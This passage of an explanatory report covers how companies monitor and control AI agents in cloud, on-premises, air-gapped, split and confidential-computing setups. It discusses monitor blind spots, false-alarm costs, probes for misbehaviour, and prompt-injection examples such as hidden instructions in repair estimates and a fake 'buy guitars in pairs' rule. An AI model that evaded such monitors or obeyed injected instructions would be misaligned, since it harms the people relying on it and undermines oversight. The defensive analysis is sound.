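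To stop a misbehaving agent, the company needs more than recordings. It also needs software that recognises misbehaviour, processors to run it, and people who respond to its alarms. Cloud providers supply some of this to their customers, but a company with its own servers has to build it, buy it or go without.

### What the company leaves behind in the cloud

Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes how Google checks for misuse of the models it rents out. Automatic classifiers look for signs that a customer is breaking Google's usage policies. If they find any, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones and ask the customer for an explanation. Google can suspend an account if the abuse is severe or continues. For some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google stores all prompts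 and replies for up to 30 days and searches them with automated tools.

A company that runs a model itself gets none of these checks and doesn't benefit from what a provider learns from other customers. Suppose a fraudster sends repair estimates with the same hidden instruction to 50 insurers. A provider that serves all of them can recognise the wording after the first attack and block it for the other 49. An insurer that runs its own agent won't have seen the wording before.

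For some customers, the loss is smaller than it seems. Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from its ordinary prompt logging by default, and other customers can apply for an exemption. The classifiers also check for breaches of Google's policies, and an agent that deletes the wrong policyholder's records may not breach any of them. The provider's checks therefore help more against people who misuse a model than against an agent that exceeds its instructions.

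### What experts report, and what nobody measured

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects experts' views for CAISI, the NIST centre that asked about agent hosting. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities. The paper includes, but does not answer, one participant's question: "How to conduct monitoring in an air-gapped, secure environment?"

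Participants and papers named other obstacles that matter on premises, including scattered logs, computing costs and a shortage of qualified staff. One participant warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". These problems also occur in the cloud, but a provider can spread the cost of solving them over many customers.

Rao and colleagues did not compare hosting arrangements or measure how often monitors miss misconduct. Comments about infrastructure, including logging, were among the less common ones. The claim that monitoring is harder on premises is therefore based on expert comments and reasoning about how the systems work. Both are plausible, but they don't establish how much harder it is.

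Joining logs into one session is harder when some of the systems are old, because their clocks may be out of sync. If two clocks differ by three minutes and an agent acts every ten seconds, a database entry can appear to belong to an action 18 steps away from the one that caused it. The session numbers described earlier would solve this, but an old system may have no field to store them in.

### A million actions a day

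A monitor's false alarms can require more staff than a company has. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 500 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. That could produce up to 1,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 167 hours.

500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 actions a day

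1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts

1,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167 staff hours

The company would need 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. If the agents took five harmful actions a day and the monitor caught four of them, only one alert in 251 would be real. Analysts who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

The company can reduce the work by scoring fewer things. The table assumes that one action in ten sends data out, deletes something or spends money, and that a session has 200 actions. An analyst takes 30 minutes to check a whole session.

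| What the monitor scores | Number a day | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Staff hours a day | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | Harmful sequences of actions that look harmless one by one |
| High-consequence actions only | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 17 | Preparation, such as collecting files, and harmful commands that the company classed as routine |
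| Whole sessions | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 2.5 | Harm done before the session ends, and attacks spread over several sessions |
| Whole sessions, with a less accurate monitor | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 25 | The same |

Scoring whole sessions helps only if the monitor uses the context to dismiss false alarms. If it flagged every session that contained a flagged action, and the false alarms fell at random, the chance of flagging a harmless session would be

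1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Analysts would then have about 900 sessions to review each day, and each session would take longer to review than a single action. To reach 0.1%, the monitor has to recognise when an unusual upload is part of the task.

Checking high-consequence actions and also scoring whole sessions would take about 20 staff hours a day with the more accurate monitor.

The monitor also needs processors. If each check occupies a GPU for half a second, a million checks a day take about 139 hours of GPU time. That would require six GPUs running around the clock, or 18 if the agents worked only eight hours a day. Running several checks together would reduce the number. The server that Google requires for one of its on-premises products has eight GPUs, according to Google Cloud's *How it works*, and they also have to run the agents' model.

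Agents can also work at night, when the company may have nobody to answer an alert. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company that can't afford this can set the monitor to respond to an alert by pausing the agent until morning. If the agent sorts insurance claims, a false alarm means losing a night's work, but a hospital or power plant may be unable to go without its agent for that long.

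### When the site is connected to the internet

A connected site can download new detection rules on the day they appear, and an outside specialist can log in to examine an alert. At an air-gapped site, someone has to bring in the rules on a disk or through a controlled transfer system, and the specialist has to travel there. If the site accepts transfers only once a month, its monitor may miss an attack that other companies learned to block weeks earlier.

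Some on-premises products depend on an outside connection. One is the connected version of Google's Gemini models, which runs on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), the company's range of systems for customers' own buildings. The customer buys and maintains the server, Google manages the software, and the customer's data stays on site, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

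The connected version runs Gemini in confidential VMs, and Google regularly checks them through attestation, a signed record of the software the hardware is running. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the VMs shut down until it returns. An agent that relies on this model can't choose new actions during a long outage, which limits how long it can run without outside supervision. However, attestation only confirms that the software is genuine and doesn't show whether the agent is misbehaving.

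Microsoft made the opposite choice in Foundry Local on Azure Local, its software for running models on a company's own servers. The model keeps running when the site loses its outside connection. Microsoft gives the example of workers on an offshore platform or at a remote mine who are using a model to look up safety procedures when the connection fails. They may need those procedures most during an outage, but an agent on the same servers could also keep running while nobody at head office can watch it.

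There are also fewer models to choose from on premises. Google Cloud lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for the connected product, although it has since announced a preview of its latest Flash models on newer hardware. A company that chooses such a product for privacy may have to use an older or smaller model both for its agents and for monitoring them.

### What air-gapped products include

Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* limit Google's generative models to installations that Google operates, so customers who run Gemini at an air-gapped site still depend on an outside operator. They can send requests to the model but may not download any part of it.

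The terms mention safety filters but don't list them. Some services may let customers change or turn off these filters, and customers that do so are solely responsible for the output. The terms don't describe any equivalent of the prompt reviews Google carries out in its cloud. They require the customer to protect Google's software and models with access logs, intrusion detection and building surveillance, but these measures are meant to stop people from copying the model and wouldn't necessarily reveal an agent that was misusing it.

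Google provides several local monitoring tools for its air-gapped system as a whole. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* mentions Prometheus, which collects measurements from machines, and Grafana, which displays them. These tools can show that an agent has started making ten times as many requests as usual, but someone still has to find out why. Google Cloud also says that the system analyses its logs with detection methods from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and keeps audit records that nobody can alter. This should help an operator recognise familiar kinds of intrusion, but Google doesn't claim that the system can detect when an agent has departed from its task.

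A complete set of content filters wouldn't fill this gap. Gemini's filters score how likely a reply is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. The categories customers can adjust are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. An agent that opens 300 policyholders' files produces nothing in any of these categories. The adjustable filters are also off by default, and Google warns that they sometimes flag harmless text.

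Google also sells Model Armor, a service that looks for prompt injections and sensitive data, according to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*. It is more relevant to agents, but it runs in the cloud, and an air-gapped site can't send prompts there.

Microsoft offers connected and disconnected versions of its on-premises system. The management software runs in Microsoft's cloud in the connected version and in a virtual machine on site in the disconnected one (Microsoft, 2026). A customer using the disconnected version keeps control of its models without an outside connection, but its own staff have to manage everything.

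Foundry Local on Azure Local is still in preview, and customers have to request access. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* lists its main components, which install and manage models, keep a catalogue of available ones, check who is allowed to use them and encrypt traffic. The list doesn't include a content filter or a behavioural monitor, so customers should assume they have to supply both unless Microsoft confirms otherwise.

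Microsoft is nevertheless making it easier to run agents on these systems. Microsoft's *Why edge AI development is still hard* (2026) announces software that lets agents search company data in several steps and use tools the customer has built, including at fully disconnected sites. It doesn't announce any means of monitoring those agents. Microsoft has said elsewhere that it is improving "telemetry visibility" in response to early users, which suggests those users found it lacking.

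Updating a disconnected machine can be laborious. For the separate edition of Foundry Local that runs on a single computer, *Microsoft Foundry Local* (da5is, 2026) describes downloading a model on a connected computer, finding its folder and copying the files across. A company would probably have to transfer a new filter model the same way. Someone also has to check the files first, because an attacker who altered the monitor could disable monitoring across the whole site.

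The company may also fall behind on ordinary software updates. When a customer operates its own air-gapped Google system, without Gemini, Google requires it to install each new release within 30 days of notice, so even a customer that complies can be a month behind. The slow patching of company servers described earlier also affects the monitor, which runs on the same kind of machines.

### Running an open-weight model without a vendor

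A company that runs an open-weight model doesn't have even a vendor's partial set of tools. The model may have been trained to refuse some requests, and this training comes with the parameters. The developer's other protections, such as classifiers and account suspensions, stay in the developer's own service.

Anyone who can change the model or its instructions can weaken the refusals that remain. An employee might do this for a good reason, such as the model refusing to analyse malicious software for the security team. If other departments use the same copy, their agents also run without those refusals.

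Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If a developer discovers that its model follows a certain kind of hidden instruction, it can correct the model in its own service for every customer at once. A company running a downloaded copy has to hear about the problem, get a corrected version and test it before its agents are safe.

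The company also has to assemble its own monitor and measure false alarms on its own agents' work. Correctly labelled examples for such tests are scarce, according to both the workshop participants and the literature, and a company with few past incidents will have little to learn from.

The monitor may also be weaker than one in the cloud. Etingov and Biswas (2026) note in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* that local models may lag behind the best cloud models on complex engineering tasks. They were writing about agents, but judging whether a long series of engineering steps is appropriate can be just as complex. If the company uses the same model for both jobs, text that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor.

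### What a company can do better on its own servers

The owner can keep every record for as long as it likes. If each of the million daily actions adds 30 kilobytes of text, the log grows by 30 gigabytes a day, or about 11 terabytes a year. A year's log would fit on one of the large drives in Google's certified server, which hold 15.36 terabytes each. The insurer could then search a year of its agents' work, including medical letters that it would never let a provider keep. The log may also reveal a lot about employees, so the insurer has to limit who can read it.

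A company that administers its own databases can also block harmful actions there. The insurer could have its claims database enforce the limit of five policyholders' files per claim. This check needs no GPU, and an analyst steps in only when an unusual claim really needs a sixth file. Cloud customers who control their database can set such limits too, but an on-premises company can also apply them to its network and machines.

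An agent's tools can restrict what it does. Etingov and Biswas, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, built agents that use simulation software to study power grids. The agents can operate the software only through 21 approved functions, such as opening a case or running a simulation. Any analysis code they write runs in a separate sandbox. The researchers used cloud models and did not test a monitor, but the same design would make monitoring easier on premises. A monitor that checks an agent's actions against the 21 functions and the order in which engineers normally use them has far less to interpret than one that watches an agent with full access to a computer.

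A narrow job should therefore allow a lower false-alarm rate. In the example above, reducing the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut the staff time needed to monitor every action from 167 hours a day to 17. Etingov and Biswas also point out that a local model's version stays the same until its owner changes it. The company can tune its monitor to that version without worrying that a vendor will suddenly change the agent's behaviour. Both advantages are smaller for a general coding agent, which may legitimately do something new every day.

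An open-weight model also gives its owner access to the model's internal calculations. As a model processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The company can collect activations from sessions in which an agent kept to its task and from others in which it tried to get around a restriction. It then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them. A simple probe calculates

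*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *a* + *b*))

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples, and *p* is the estimated probability of misbehaviour. If the layer produces 5,000 numbers, the probe needs about 5,000 multiplications for each token, while a model with 30 billion parameters needs roughly 30 billion. A probe can therefore score everything the agent writes at almost no extra cost, before the harness carries out an action. It might also detect an evasion that the agent doesn't mention in its text.

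Cloud providers can also read the activations of the models they run, but their customers usually can't. Companies that run Gemini on their own premises can't either. Google's terms for the air-gapped version forbid them to extract any part of the model, and the connected version runs in confidential VMs, whose memory the server's owner shouldn't be able to read. A company that wants to monitor activations has to choose an open-weight model and give up the vendor's filters and support.

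How well probes would work in practice is uncertain. A probe trained on staged misbehaviour may learn to recognise the staging, and the company has to train a new probe when it changes the model. Rao and colleagues cite a "growing consensus" that rigorous evaluation needs access to a model's internals, but that view was originally about testing models before release. They also cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Developers often release a model's parameters without its training data, so a company that can read every activation may still lack the data it needs to interpret them.

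## Can an agent be split between hosts to keep data private and monitoring strong?

A company loses the model provider's checks if it runs its whole agent in-house, but gives the provider its data if it rents the whole agent. Two approaches can reduce this trade-off. Split hosting keeps the sandbox and files on the customer's machines, while the model and often the harness stay in the provider's data centre. Confidential computing leaves the agent in the data centre but encrypts its memory, so that the machines' operator should be unable to read it.

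### How a distant harness runs commands

In May 2026 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced sandboxes that customers host themselves while Anthropic runs the harness. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI also runs the harness for its agents, and the customer can supply the machine where commands run, such as a laptop, a container or a rented sandbox.

The customer installs a small program, the worker, on that machine. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how the worker gets its instructions. When someone starts a task, Anthropic adds it to a queue. The worker contacts Anthropic, claims the task and downloads the agent's stored notes. When the model requests a command, such as one that runs a test, the worker runs it locally and sends back the result. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an equivalent program that keeps a connection open and receives commands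 through it.

In both designs, the customer's machine starts every connection, so the firewall can reject all incoming ones. Outsiders can't connect to the sandbox, but the provider's commands still arrive through the connection the machine opened. An attacker who took over the provider's harness could run commands in every connected sandbox, with whatever permissions each sandbox's owner had given it. The customer therefore still needs the network limits and narrow permissions described earlier.

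The agent may also need a tool inside the customer's network, such as a database of support tickets. Both providers offer a tunnel for this, in which a program in the customer's network connects to the provider and receives requests for the tool through that connection. Anthropic's tunnel runs over the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* explains that encryption prevents Cloudflare from reading the requests or replies, but Cloudflare does learn the address of the customer's machine and the timing and volume of the traffic. The encryption doesn't hide anything from Anthropic, because its model has to read the replies.

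A tunnel can leave a gap in the customer's logs. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* says ChatGPT's compliance logs record when someone uses the connected app, but the tunnel doesn't add its individual requests to them. A company that needs to know exactly which records an agent requested should log the requests on the tool server.

### Who secures each side?

Anthropic's *Security model* makes Anthropic responsible for protecting the queue and keeping its customers' sessions apart. The customer has to build and secure the sandbox, limit its outgoing traffic and protect the worker's key. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox, so it can't tell whether someone has planted malicious software there.

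Anyone with the worker's key can claim any task in its queue. If several employees share a queue, an agent that finds the key could interfere with other people's tasks. Anthropic suggests separate queues for groups that should not trust one another. Anthropic can detect unusual use of a key but can't know that the key has leaked, so the customer has to cancel a leaked key. Code the agent writes can also read OpenAI's key, but that key only allows a machine to be connected to the service.

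The customer also has to clean up after failures. The worker normally deletes its copy of the agent's notes when a session ends, but if the worker crashes, the copy stays on the disk, and another session that uses that disk might be able to read it.

### A bank's coding agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to fix a rounding error in the program that calculates mortgage interest. The bank rents the model and harness from a provider and runs the sandbox on its own servers, where it keeps its source code.

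| Part | Location | Who could read the source code there | Who could stop the agent there | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference | Provider | Provider, for everything the agent has read | Provider, by refusing to reply | The model gets no new results from the sandbox |
| Harness | Provider | Provider, for everything in the session record | Provider, or the bank by interrupting the session | The harness can't send commands to the sandbox |
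| Sandbox | Bank | Bank, for all the code it puts there | Bank, by shutting down the machine | A running command may fail or continue unsupervised |
| Data and memory | Code at the bank; session record and notes with the provider | Bank, for all the code; provider, for what the record and notes contain | Bank, by withdrawing access to the code | Each side keeps its own data but can't get new data from the other |
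| Monitor | One on each side | Each side, for the records it holds | Either side, using the controls above | Each monitor sees only its own side |

At first, most of the code stays at the bank. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, which describes a similar service for its coding agent, says that copies of the code, secrets and any files a session creates stay on the customer's machines. Anthropic still receives whatever the model reads.

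If the bank has 50,000 source files and the agent reads 60, the provider receives about 0.1% of them. But if the bank runs 200 such tasks a day, and each agent picks its files at random, the proportion that no agent has read after ten working days is

(1 − 60/50,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9%

Real tasks often return to the same files, so the provider would take longer to receive most of the code. Even so, split hosting won't keep code private for long if agents work on all of it. It better protects files that the agent never needs, such as customer records, provided the bank keeps them out of the sandbox.

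The provider may also keep what it receives. Anthropic stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and a legal order could require Anthropic to hand them over. Customers that host only the sandbox can't get zero data retention for these sessions. A bank that chose split hosting for privacy could therefore leave more of its code stored with Anthropic than if it sent prompts to the model under a zero-retention agreement.

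To stop the agent, the bank has to cancel the session and shut down its own machine. Anthropic lets users interrupt a running session, but a background program in the sandbox might continue. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that deleting a session doesn't shut down the customer's machine. If the bank shuts down only the machine, software that automatically supplies sandboxes might start another when the session next needs one. If the bank suspects an attack, it should also cancel the worker's key.

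A broken link is less dangerous here than in the cold store described earlier, because it separates the part that chooses actions from the machine that runs them. With Anthropic's service, a new task waits in the queue until a worker connects. OpenAI's service waits up to five minutes for the machine to connect, then rejects the request. If the link breaks while a command is running, the command may fail, and OpenAI's service doesn't restart it when the connection returns. If that command was halfway through changing a test database, someone at the bank should check the database before the agent tries again.

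Split hosting does improve monitoring, because the provider can still check the model's text for misuse while the bank records the programs and connections in the sandbox. The bank's records can show side effects that the provider misses, as in the earlier example of a package that secretly copies files. But the bank has to match its records to the provider's session and have someone ready to respond.

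### Bringing the harness in-house

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers can also run the harness. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) says they can run it in their own cloud or on premises. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports that the customer runs the server, its database and the workers. The model stays outside the customer's environment, so prompts must still be sent out to it.

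The bank would then hold the session history and credentials itself, and a zero-retention agreement could cover the prompts. The bank could send the prompts to Anthropic, to another cloud that offers Claude, or through its own gateway. A gateway could remove passwords from the prompts and refuse to send files from a restricted folder. If the connection to one provider failed, the bank could switch to another without losing the record of the task.

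Under zero retention, the provider couldn't search the bank's past sessions for misuse. But the bank gets a log of every tool call and result, which it can export to its existing security software.

The bank also has to update and configure the server, database and firewall. Anthropic recommends its own hosting to most companies that use its coding agent, and tells those that host sessions themselves to assign engineers to the work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but the staffing problems of on-premises monitoring suggest it is right that self-hosting takes engineers' time.

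### How a confidential VM keeps its operator out

Split hosting can't hide the code that the model reads, because the model needs it unencrypted. A confidential VM lets the model work on unencrypted text inside the processor while hiding that text from the people who run the server.

The processor creates an encryption key for the VM and never gives it to the host's software. It encrypts the VM's data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. Programs in the VM work normally, but a hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only encrypted data. The hypervisor also controls the VM's memory tables, so it could swap one page for another. To prevent this, the processor in AMD's version, SEV-SNP, keeps and checks its own record of which VM owns each page.

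Encryption alone isn't enough, because the operator could start a VM with altered software that copies the bank's code to someone else. The bank therefore asks for attestation before sending anything. It sends a random number *n*, and a security processor in the chip returns a signed report:

*R* = Sign_*k*(*m*, *n*, *H*(*p*))

Here *m* is a fingerprint of the software the VM started with, and *H*(*p*) is a fingerprint of a public key *p* that the VM has just created. The signing key *k* belongs to the chip, and the chip's maker vouches for it.

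The bank checks the signature and compares *m* with the fingerprint of the software it has approved. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. The fingerprint of *p* prevents the operator from attaching its own key to a genuine report.

If everything matches, the bank uses *p* to encrypt the key to its source code and sends the encrypted key to the VM. Only the VM can decrypt it. Engineers call this step key release. If anyone changes the approved software, *m* changes and the bank doesn't release the key. The bank has to approve a new fingerprint after every legitimate update.

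The model usually runs on a GPU, which the VM's encryption doesn't cover, so the bank needs a GPU with its own confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's H100. The GPU provides a separate attestation report, exchanges encrypted data with the VM and rejects requests from the host.

### Omega: several agents in one confidential VM

Running each agent in its own confidential VM would be slow and expensive. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds and note that an AMD server can run only about 500 such VMs. Their system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential VM and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate the agents from the software that controls them.

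The trusted monitor runs at the highest level. It is a small program that checks the other software as it starts and controls which memory each level can use. It doesn't judge the agents' behaviour. The next level contains the software that schedules the agents, checks their requests and writes the log. The agents and the model run at the lowest level. The agents have separate memory and no direct network access, so every message to a tool or another agent must pass through the level above.

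Omega also shortens attestation by separately checking the parts that rarely change, so it can reuse those results. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. For each new request, Omega then checks only the input and output, which added about 0.2 seconds.

The researchers compared Omega with three other arrangements on a server with one H100 GPU. The agents used a model with 8 billion parameters to perform tasks on websites, such as managing orders.

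| Compared with giving each agent its own | Omega's time per turn | Omega's start-up time | Omega's memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 36% longer on average | 3.3 times as long | 1.54 GiB more in total |
| Ordinary VM | 7% longer on average | 65 times shorter | About one-sixth |
| Confidential VM | 5–20% shorter | 181 times shorter | About one-tenth |

These figures come from a prototype that lacked the separation by privilege level. The researchers measured it without the protected start-up sequence and left out the time needed to calculate fingerprints. They estimated the time the missing separation would add from a small test in which switching between levels took about 0.01 milliseconds. By their count, a ten-turn task needs 46 switches, which would add about half a millisecond. That estimate is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the finished barrier would withstand an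 attack by the agent.

Bodea and colleagues also used a mathematical proof tool to check the attestation protocol. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are reliable, so it doesn't cover attacks that break the hardware.

Confidential computing is also harder to adopt than ordinary isolation. Lu and colleagues give confidential containers their highest security rating but low ratings for compatibility, ease of deployment and working with the host. A bank that uses a commercial model would need the provider to offer the model inside a confidential VM. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide to self-hosted sandboxes includes this option.

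### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with cheap equipment. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

In *Battering RAM*, a team led from KU Leuven built an interposer for about $50. It behaved normally while the server started and then redirected memory addresses, which got around the processor's checks. The attack worked against AMD's SEV-SNP and against Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs instead of whole VMs.

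*WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, both by groups that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited the fact that writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. By recording these patterns, the researchers could work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. *WireTap* did this for SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* extended the attack to the newer DDR5 and to Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

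An operator with a stolen signing key could send the bank a valid report for a machine with no protection. The bank would check the signature, find the right fingerprint and release the key to its source code. *TEE.fail* showed that forged reports could also undermine the protection of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Omega is not designed to prevent them either, or to prevent side-channel attacks, including the processor leaks between tenants described earlier.

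The attacks require someone to install a circuit board, so confidential VMs are still useful against a criminal who breaks into the host's software from another country or an administrator who works remotely. They protect least against an operator that tampers with its own servers, whether willingly or because a government compels it. The bank therefore still has to trust the data centre's staff and physical security. Edge devices are even more exposed because whoever holds one can take it apart in private.

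### Can a monitor work inside the encrypted machine?

The encryption that protects the bank's code in a confidential VM also hides the agent from the host's security tools. The cloud host can still see the VM's network connections and shut the VM down, but it can't search the memory for malicious programs or stolen passwords, even if the agent misbehaves.

The bank and the provider could solve this by putting a monitor inside the encrypted VM, at a higher privilege level than the agent. The monitor would read the agent's requests and send out only an alarm or a short verdict. Its fingerprint would be in the attestation report, so both sides could confirm that the agreed version was running before the bank released its key. The provider would have some protection against misuse without reading the code, and the bank would know which rules the monitor applied. They would still have to agree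 on those rules and on who receives the alarms.

Omega implements part of this. Its policy engine checks each message to a tool or another agent before delivery. A rule can restrict the destination, the function and its settings, limit the number of calls, or require a person's approval. Omega also keeps an encrypted log with numbered entries, which makes tampering detectable, as in the cold store. The user receives the relevant part of the log with each result and can check that it came from a genuine copy of Omega.

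The researchers tested the rules with five kinds of attack on simulated tools. In one, the agent had to buy a guitar, but an injected instruction claimed that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule that allowed only one purchase stopped the second. Without rules, each kind of attack succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts. With rules, none succeeded, although stopping one kind depended on a person refusing to approve the action. The researchers wrote each rule with its attack in mind, so the result shows that the engine enforces its rules but not whether a bank would think of the right ones.

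Blocking an attack also didn't ensure that the agent finished its work. With the largest model tested, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack. This fell to 71% when the input contained a malicious instruction, and rose to 81% when the rules were also active. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for a reply from the model.

These rules cover messages to tools and other agents, and apart from counting calls, they check each message separately. They could stop the bank's agent from sending code to an unapproved server, but they couldn't detect that it had read far more files than it needed to fix a rounding error. Detecting that would take a behavioural monitor like the ones OpenAI runs on its own agents, and Omega doesn't include one. Such a monitor is often a language model itself, so it would need time on the confidential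 GPU and a fingerprint that both the bank and the provider had approved.
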